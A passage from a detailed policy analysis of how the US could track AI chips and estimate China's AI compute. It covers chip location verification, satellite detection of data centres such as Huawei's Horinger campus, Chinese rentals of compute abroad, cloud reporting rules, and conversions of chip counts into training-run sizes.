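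The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The owner installs a small open-source program that reads data from the machines but cannot change their settings. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the GPU also signs a report on its own state, and Nvidia checks the signature daily or on demand. Nvidia's introduction to the release describes inventory, fault alerts and integrity checks, but not estimating location from signal delay.

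By 30 November, Nvidia was presenting Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling. It announced that day that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites.

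This rule would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but most chips are still outside the system. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Signed reports are not available for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100s and H200s in several smuggling cases and the H200s licensed for China. Researchers have already made a rough version of signal-delay location work on an H100, so the hardware is probably not the obstacle.

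Smugglers will not run the program voluntarily, so it would be most useful if Nvidia compared the chips that report with the chips it has sold, and asked about the rest. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answers, which is one reason CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to operate the servers. Huang told the Senate in December that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to the *Statement of Jensen Huang*.

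### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has long combined visits with remote monitoring. Between inspections, it monitors stored material with cameras in containers that would reveal any tampering. Some nuclear sites also use laser scanners, which detect movement around a guarded object even if someone has faked the video. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that nobody was using the stands for banned work.

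Similar cameras could show that servers had not left a data centre, but the IAEA's experience in Iraq shows the risk of relying on such checks alone. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the agency concentrated its inspections on individual declared facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. Accurate results from those sites could not reveal what Iraq had not declared. The agency later adopted what it calls a state-level approach, in which it considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities and adjusts its inspections accordingly.

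A chip registry could repeat the mistake if it relied on owners to declare their chips. A registry that started from the factories' serial numbers would be much safer, because it would list each chip before anyone could hide it. Someone would then have to account for every chip or explain why it could not be found.

Older chips would still be hard to trace, because several million left the factories before any registry existed and many have changed hands since. Nvidia and the server makers could supply the serial numbers and first buyers from their records, but finding the later owners would take years. An American registry also wouldn't include Huawei's chips. Analysts would still need production estimates and other evidence about China as a whole to track those, much as the IAEA uses evidence about a country as a whole to assess its nuclear programme.

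### The dispute over hidden access

Some opponents doubt that chip tracking can work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that the basic technique is impossible, though it has not been tried at scale against determined smugglers.

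A more difficult objection is that a chip able to report to a foreign company might also carry out that company's other commands. In 2025, China's cybersecurity agency asked Nvidia whether its products contained "backdoors", or hidden ways in, that could give the United States access. Nvidia denied that they did. According to The Decoder, software experts told Reuters that location checks were possible without compromising security.

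In a location check, the chip signs a random number and sends it back, which reveals roughly where the chip is but nothing about the models or data on it. Customers can read the source code of Nvidia's monitoring program to see what it collects, but they cannot inspect the chip's built-in software as easily. A suspicious government would still have to take part of Nvidia's denial on trust.

Proposals to go further have given Beijing some grounds for concern. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow down any chip not shown to be in a permitted place. A government could use the same mechanism to shut down a foreign data centre during a political dispute. Congress could address this risk by requiring location checks and forbidding remote shutdown. The checks would be less effective against smugglers, but foreign buyers would have less reason to fear them.

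A flaw in new software installed on every server might also let an attacker disrupt thousands of machines at once, and a central registry would show spies where the world's most valuable chips are. Designers can limit the damage by making the program read-only and recording only a rough location. A country name is enough for most export rules and would be of little use to a thief.

The effect of these checks on sales is uncertain. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve foreign trust in American technology. Buyers who lose that trust could turn to Huawei, though it makes too few chips to replace Nvidia for many of them. IAPS argues that reliable checks could help sales by reducing the need to ban or license exports to whole countries. That benefit depends on Washington relaxing its rules for buyers who accept the checks, because otherwise a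 buyer such as a Malaysian data centre would take on an extra burden and get nothing in return.

Finally, critics question how much a chip's location reveals about who is using it and for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters reply that a location check only has to tell investigators where to look first, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues. This is a good answer when chips have been moved, but it does not help when a Chinese company rents chips that never leave Singapore, since they would pass every check described here.

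## Finding data centres and learning who uses them

A location check needs a list of chips and an owner who responds. Huawei has no reason to give Washington a list or answer its checks, and neither does anyone running smuggled Nvidia chips. Analysts look for the buildings that hold those chips, because thousands of AI chips in one place need power and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

### What gives a data centre away

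Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its public database of large AI data centres, describes a typical search, which starts with a news story, company announcement or social media post that names a town or county. Researchers then scan the area in images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. These images are free and frequent but only sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Once the researchers have a candidate, they buy commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which let them count the fans on a cooling unit.

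From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together set it apart.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Boxes with fans, on the roof or around the building | How much heat the computers give off |
| Backup generators | A row of boxes beside the building, some with exhaust stacks | Roughly how much power the owner plans to use |
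| Substation | A slab with electrical gear and cables; in China, often a building with cables coming out | A connection to the grid |

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes this equipment as the main reason large sites can be found.

Documents supply details that images lack. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and how powerful each one is. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators announce large new customers, and companies sometimes disclose chip counts to investors. Epoch AI can estimate which chips are inside from sales records of what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

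Plans change and companies choose what to publish, so *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of a Wisconsin data centre, which a permit alone would not have revealed.

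### From megawatts to chips

An analyst with a clear image can estimate a site's IT power, meaning the electricity that goes to its computers and network equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

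The number of chips then follows from the power of the whole site:

chips = site power ÷ (server power per chip × network overhead × cooling and electrical overhead)

Suppose a young cloud company has a 300-megawatt site full of Nvidia's GB200 processors. The real power use of these chips is available from SpaceX's share prospectus, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites for the company's data centre in Memphis. It lists about 110,000 of them drawing 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other computers. It then adds 40% for cooling and electrical losses, or 20% if the operator is one of the giant cloud companies. The total is about 3.05 kilowatts per chip:

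300,000 kW ÷ 3.05 kW ≈ 98,000 chips

At 2.5 H100e each, they would amount to about 245,000 H100e.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the 300 megawatts came from counting cooling units, there is about an 80% chance that the site could hold between 70,000 and 138,000 chips. Estimates so far have been between 77% and 118% of reference values, but this is a weak test because Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit those same values.

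Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at the Wisconsin site for evaporative cooling towers and calculated a power of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Comparing several sources of evidence makes such mistakes easier to catch. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

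### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies these methods to one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings on land where villages used to stand.

The cooling equipment showed which buildings were likely to hold AI chips. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye excluded that zone because modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need far more cooling. Four finished buildings in the south and west zones had dense rows of cooling units, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. According to Huawei's documents, the campus has servers designed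 mainly for training and running large models.

A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers looked for signs of activity. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts". A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour.

Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, applies these signs to each building. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but there was no vapour and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. By 12 May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Three of the four buildings were running by August. A local government notice from September implied that the fourth was complete, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers.

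To estimate how full the buildings were, Epoch AI used a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the Horinger area, which reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217. The three operating buildings account for 170 of those. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were installed, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

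Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 1.11 million H100e. Horinger had roughly 7% of that capacity, or between 3% and 13% using the low and high ends of its range.

No outsider has seen which chips are in the racks, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales. Horinger therefore cannot be used to test those estimates independently. The inference is plausible, since the site would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. The occupancy rate is also uncertain because it describes the whole area, which may include emptier buildings than Huawei's. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three operating buildings, they would hold about 107,000 H100e, or 10% of Colossus 2's capacity.

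The type of chip matters because sites with the same power can differ greatly in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site with almost the same IT power as Horinger but less than half the compute, because it probably uses Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another large site in Inner Mongolia.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Likely chips | H100e | H100e per MW |
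|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | Huawei 910C | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | Huawei 910C and 910B | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 190 |

Huawei's Horinger site has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute. An analyst who compared the two sites by power alone would overestimate Horinger's compute by a factor of about two and a half.

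Horinger's capacity as a share of Colossus 2's will probably shrink before it grows. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.82 million H100e in early 2027, when Horinger would have about 104,000, or 6% as much. A fifth AI building should raise Horinger's capacity to 141,000 H100e in early 2028. One report suggests that the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed this.

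### Could a site stay hidden?

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search covered places that somebody had already written about or that looked like data centres, so it could have missed a site whose owner avoided publicity and disguised the buildings.

Many data centres are missing from the public record, even though few owners are trying to hide them. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 megawatts. Sites this small attract less press coverage, but together they could hold a lot of compute.

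A gigawatt data centre would be very hard to conceal, but smaller ones can be less obvious. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no cooling fans that are easy to see from above, yet each can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

Making an AI data centre look like an ordinary one would be easier. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centres in China with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, an average of roughly 24 megawatts. It also found that published estimates of the country's total differed 15-fold. At 3.05 kilowatts per chip, 5,000 GB200s need only about 15 megawatts, so a site with that many would be smaller than average. Its dense cooling might still attract attention, as it did at Horinger, but the owner could spread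 the servers through a larger building.

A developer could also link several sites of this size. Ten would hold 125,000 H100e, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two months at 40% of peak speed. Slow connections between the sites would make the run take longer, perhaps much longer. The developer would have to keep builders, technicians and power company staff quiet at all ten sites.

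This is why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. If Nvidia's records included 50,000 chips that investigators could not place at any known site, they would know to look for them. This method would not work for Huawei's chips, because 50,000 910Cs are only about 6% of the 907,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026, which is less than the error in that estimate. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, through which even one worker, such as an electrician, could reveal a site that satellite analysts had not thought to examine. These methods have worked under other agreements.

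### Owners, tenants and users

An image of Colossus 2 shows cooling fans and gas turbines, but not who owns or uses the chips. Company announcements and press reports show that SpaceXAI owns them and that Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use them, but many rental deals remain secret.

Users are even harder to identify in China. VNET, which operates the Bayin Ulanqab site, rents space to other companies, and Epoch AI can say only that the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. ByteDance is a private company, so it does not have to publish accounts that would show which sites it uses.

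Chinese companies can get access to restricted chips by renting them abroad. Under US rules, Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries need a licence to buy these chips. Until November 2026, however, they could usually rent them from a cloud company without one.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with a suitcase of hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, using a subsidiary registered there, and planned to bring the finished model home. Carrying the drives was faster than sending so much data over the internet. If each server held eight chips, the company could use about 2,400. None of the chips crossed a border, so customs inspections would not have detected the arrangement, and a location check would have shown only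 that the chips were in Malaysia.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists other examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Much of the region's new capacity will serve Chinese customers under five- to seven-year contracts.

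### How much Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated the most US-designed compute that Chinese companies could be renting. King started with all the chips sold and subtracted those that are not available.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud service | 16 million |
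| Remove what American AI labs use | 11 million |
| Remove other buyers' chips that are not for rent | 9 million |

The result is an extreme upper limit, since it would require every rentable chip to serve a Chinese customer. For a lower limit, King added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported and got 670,000 H100e. King thinks the true figure is probably close to that, which would be about 7% of the rentable total.

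ChinaTalk's simulation produced a median of 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The largest project was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

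That multiplier is the weakest step because no data exist to set it. The known projects are also uncertain. INF Tech's and Tencent's chips total only about 43,000 H100e, so most of both estimates must come from other deals, including a few very large ones whose chip counts outsiders have to guess. Some of those clusters may also be unfinished, so the estimates may include chips that are not yet running. King and ChinaTalk drew on much of the same reporting, so the similarity of their figures only modestly supports either one.

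Data-centre leases provide a partly independent check. Everlyn and colleagues expect the overseas capacity leased by China's biggest internet companies to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. If GB200s filled all of the current capacity, it would hold about 650,000 chips, or 1.6 million H100e. The real number is lower because some of the space holds ordinary servers or is still empty. But the 2 gigawatts exclude hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. A total of around a million H100e is therefore plausible and could be too low.

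Chinese companies can probably use this compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in signals between China and the data centres. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second in an engineer's command from Beijing hardly matters. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also suggest that large-scale training abroad is already happening. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a greater obstacle than the delay.

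### The law in December 2026

EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS announced its November rule on remote access without saying how much computing power was involved. Many existing rentals were probably still running in early December, because data centres have until February to comply. The estimates by King and ChinaTalk both predate the rule. A new estimate in the spring could show whether the rentals had stopped or moved.

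They could, for example, move to the United States. The rule covers data centres abroad, and Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating inside the country is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in an American data centre. CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Treasury Secretary in December to deal with this gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would also cover it.

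Tan found little evidence about how many Chinese companies rent in the United States. They have probably preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. But Tan warned in May 2026, before BIS issued the rule, that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage them to reconsider renting in the United States.

An older and narrower restriction applies to Americans wherever the chips are. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Americans may need a licence to provide services for training an AI model if they know that the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A cloud company that asks its customers few questions will rarely know this.

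### What cloud companies can see

A cloud company knows who signed the contract, who pays the bill, how many chips the customer has reserved, and for how long. Its systems can also record how busy the chips are and how much power they draw. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which providers use these records to calculate each customer's total compute with the same formula used for a training run.

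INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. That is 7% of the operations used to train Grok 4, so the cluster would need about three and a half years to repeat that training run. Tan seems right that such a cluster is suited to adapting frontier models but not to training new ones. Even if the provider did not measure how busy the chips were, its bills would show 5 million chip-hours, and an auditor could estimate the number of operations by assuming a typical rate of use.

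Activity patterns can suggest what the chips are being used for. A large training run usually keeps thousands of linked chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand from a model's users rises and falls with the time of day. Scher and Thiergart doubt that signals such as power draw can reliably identify the work if the customer is trying to disguise it. Looking at the customer's code would be more reliable. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, though Tan notes that they are technically able to.

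The customer's identity is the easiest detail to falsify. A shell company can sign the contract, and a virtual private network can hide where its users are. If providers had to report every customer with more than 1,000 chips, a company that wanted 15,000 could avoid being reported by renting 750 through each of 20 shell companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Splitting the order also makes the chips less useful for a large training run, which needs fast connections that chips at different providers lack.

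### Should they have to report it?

ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served customers with headquarters in China, and none would say. Mandatory reporting would replace much of the guesswork in the rental estimates, even if the government blocked no customers. The Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but did not put it into force.

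Privacy is a serious objection, because even billing records can reveal what a customer is doing. A competitor could infer from a sudden increase in a start-up's chip-hours that it was training a new model, and the reports would be an attractive target for spies. The government could limit the harm by collecting only the customer's identity, the location of the chips and the total compute, and only from the largest customers. It would not need access to customers' data or code, and small customers, including most universities and ordinary businesses, would not appear in the reports.

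Providers would also have to pay to check their customers, and would lose some business because customers who value secrecy may choose a provider that does not report. Tan says foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. Few could do so soon, since Chinese suppliers have hardly any chips to spare for export. The risk will grow if that shortage ends, especially in Southeast Asia, where Tan expects the market for rented data-centre space to grow 42% faster than in the rest of the world.

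For intelligence agencies, a reporting rule has an advantage over a ban because it lets Chinese developers keep renting from American cloud companies. US law allows the agencies to collect information from those companies about foreigners abroad, which may reveal something about a developer's progress. How much they learn this way is not public, and a developer with sensitive work would probably avoid American providers anyway.

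Congress is considering a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a story by the news agency IANS. This would help companies that suspect a customer but fear the legal consequences of saying so. It would not produce a reliable count of misuse, because companies that earn a lot from suspicious customers have little reason to report them.

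Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers submit reports twice a year. A large training run can take only weeks, so a report might arrive months after the run has finished. Monthly reports on the few largest customers would give earlier warning, and providers already have the figures from billing.

Foreign cloud companies will be the hardest to include. BIS can make reporting a condition of the licences they need for American chips, but it must then check their reports. Tan cites government audits that found BIS was already struggling to enforce its hardware rules. A provider in Johor could protect a valuable tenant by recording it under the name of a local shell company, and BIS would need the tenant's ownership records or a source inside the provider to find out.

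## Turning chip counts into a security assessment

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it bought legally, smuggled chips, chips made in China, or chips it rents in Johor. To judge what China can do with AI, an analyst has to add up these sources without counting any chip twice, then work out how much of the total one developer could use for a single model.

### A balance sheet for China

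The calculation is

compute China can use = legal imports + smuggled chips + home production + rented compute − retired or idle chips

The table gives figures for roughly the end of 2025, before any deductions. The smuggling figure is Epoch AI's estimate, and the figures for the other three sources come from ChinaTalk.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
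| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Home production | 900,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Total in China | 2.0 million | 1.5 to 3.0 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total China can use | 3.0 million | 2.4 to 4.3 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies. H20s provide nearly half of the legally imported computing power, and H800s, an earlier Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, provide another quarter. Huawei made about 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of China's domestic production, and nine smaller companies made the rest.

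The ranges for the two totals assume that the errors in the rows are independent. The distance from each total's median to its limit is the square root of the sum of the squares of the same distances in the rows. ChinaTalk, whose own median is 2.8 million, gives a wider range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, apparently because it added up the lower limits and the upper limits, as it did for smuggling. Some errors, such as a mistake in converting chips to H100e, would push all four estimates in the same direction, so the best range is probably between the two.

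ChinaTalk did not deduct burned-out chips from its total, but the correction would probably be small. A100s and A800s, the oldest chips on its list, account for only 100,000 H100e, so excluding all of them would lower the total by about 3%. Smuggled chips may fail more often because Nvidia won't service them, but even if a tenth of them had failed, the loss would be 66,000 H100e.

Idle chips are a bigger problem. Analysts should subtract them when estimating how much AI work China is doing today, but not when estimating what China could do in six months, because the chips' owners can switch them on.

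The total also depends on the unit used to count chips. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, the total in China would rise from 2.0 million to 3.3 million. A good assessment would therefore have separate balance sheets for training and inference.

China's stock has grown since 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspect server trade in public statistics for the year, with average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, that would be 220,000 chips, which would add 550,000 H100e to China's stock if they all arrived there. With about 40,000 legally imported H200s, these additions would bring China's total to about 3.5 million H100e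 by the end of 2026, not counting new chips from the smaller Chinese makers.

China's total would be about 70% higher than a year earlier. But the world's rated compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, so China's share would have fallen from about 10% to 7%.

### Why published shares range from 5% to 14%

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute. In October, it estimated that about 10% had ended up in China. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e would be 14% of the world total. All three figures can be roughly right because they measure different things.

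The next table starts with Epoch AI's April count and adds one source at a time. It uses the balance sheet's figures and Epoch AI's later estimate of a world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Chips counted | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| The above and chips from smaller Chinese makers | 1.4 million | 7% |
| The above and smuggled chips | 2.0 million | 10% |
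| The above and chips rented abroad | 3.0 million | 15% |

The October figure of 10% comes from customs and production data, so it measures where chips are, regardless of who owns them. It probably includes many smuggled servers, since Chinese importers often declare them. It also covers part of 2026, so its close match with the third row is partly luck.

China's share is higher if analysts count chips instead of computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story on the same data, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

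Rented chips can appear in more than one national total. In the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, each chip has an American owner, a Malaysian location and a Chinese user. An analyst who adds these chips to China's total has to remove them from the American total before comparing the two countries.

The databases are also revised. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April, so the 5% figure no longer reflects what that database counts. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI (2026) had corrected an error that inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, about as much compute as the database had attributed to all Chinese companies combined.

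### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk also estimated China's compute from the work its chips do, and again got 2.8 million H100e. The two researchers compared numbers only after they had finished, and ChinaTalk took the agreement as a sign that the estimates might be on the right track.

The ChinaTalk demand estimate starts with the compute needed to serve users, from chatbots and business software to video recommendations. It then makes these steps:

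- Serving all users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously.
- These chips are busy 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them.
- Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
- Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8 million.

The answer depends largely on the 20% used in the last step, which ChinaTalk based on conversations and common estimates. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. The result is 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

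The method also allows for idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work and dividing by 20% adjusts for them again. On average, about 237,000 H100e are serving users and 34,000 are training. If those 271,000 are 20% of the stock, the stock is only 1.4 million.

The training estimate also looks low. ChinaTalk based it on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 and arrived at 298 million H100e-hours a year for the whole country. A stock of 2.8 million H100e can supply about 25 billion H100e-hours a year, so training would use just over 1% of that. More training would raise the demand estimate, but nobody knows by how much. For now, the agreement between the two ChinaTalk figures adds little confidence in either.

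An official Chinese figure may be a better check. A reader of ChinaTalk's supply estimate pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, about what an H100 can do in 16-bit arithmetic. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as official Chinese figures usually are, the total would be about 1.6 million H100e. That is near the lower end of the range for chips in China, which would make sense if officials had missed some of the smuggled chips.

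### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The H200s in Hong Kong are a good test of which chips an assessment should count. The figure of 600,000 comes from a Reuters story of 6 November 2026, which AsiaOne reprinted as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

The number is plausible, given Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025 and the licences that BIS had approved by May. But Reuters attributed the number to two unnamed people, which is weak evidence for such a large figure, and did not report who owns the chips.

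| Question | Count the 600,000? |
|---|---|
| How many chips have gone to China as US export law defines it? | Yes |
| How many chips are in mainland China? | No |
| How much compute can Chinese developers use today? | No |
| How much could they use within months if Beijing agreed? | Yes |

The chips are of little use in Hong Kong. Running them all would take about 900 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August that most of the licensed chips had to stay in the city, which could not power them.

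Mainland prices suggest that few of the stockpiled chips have crossed the border. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there (over $100,000 per chip), about three times as much as a year earlier. Prices would probably have risen less if a large part of the stockpile were reaching the mainland, although growing demand also pushed them up.

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so releasing the whole stockpile would add 600,000 H100e, or about 17%, to the compute in China. That is about two-thirds of what Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The chips would be especially useful for training. IFP estimates that with chips of this generation, Chinese developers could build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

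Beijing may never release all the stockpiled chips. In July, The Information reported that approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference. It makes sense to record the stockpile on a separate line, as compute that could become available a few months after Beijing decides to release it.

Analysts should not count ordered chips until they arrive. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price. They are still good evidence that these companies are short of compute, because few buyers would spend that much on weaker cards if they could get enough good ones.

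### From chips to training runs

The formula for training compute turns a number of chips into a model that someone could train. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed:

100,000 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

This calculation uses the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that managed to train in 8-bit arithmetic would get twice as many operations, so an analyst should state which precision each figure assumes. Here are the results for other groups of chips, under the same assumptions.

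| Chips | H100e | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| VNET's Bayin Ulanqab site | 123,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2 in Memphis | 1.11 million | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| All chips in China, end of 2025 | 2.0 million | 6.2 × 10^27 |

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025. The Bayin Ulanqab site could match that in about four months, and Horinger in six. A cluster of 10,000 H200s, the number several Chinese internet companies have reportedly obtained, would take about four years.

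Developers rarely publish the training compute of their newest models. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they would now take about 5 × 10^27 operations. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A 90-day run of that size would need about 1.6 million H100e in 16-bit arithmetic, or most of the chips China had on its territory at the end of 2025.

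No developer could use all of those chips, because most of them are serving users. IFP estimates that inference takes up to two-thirds of the industry's compute worldwide. If it took two-thirds of China's 2.0 million H100e, about 670,000 would be left for training and research. Five large developers sharing these equally would each have about 130,000, enough for 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is slightly less than Grok 4's training compute and less than a tenth of the extrapolated frontier.

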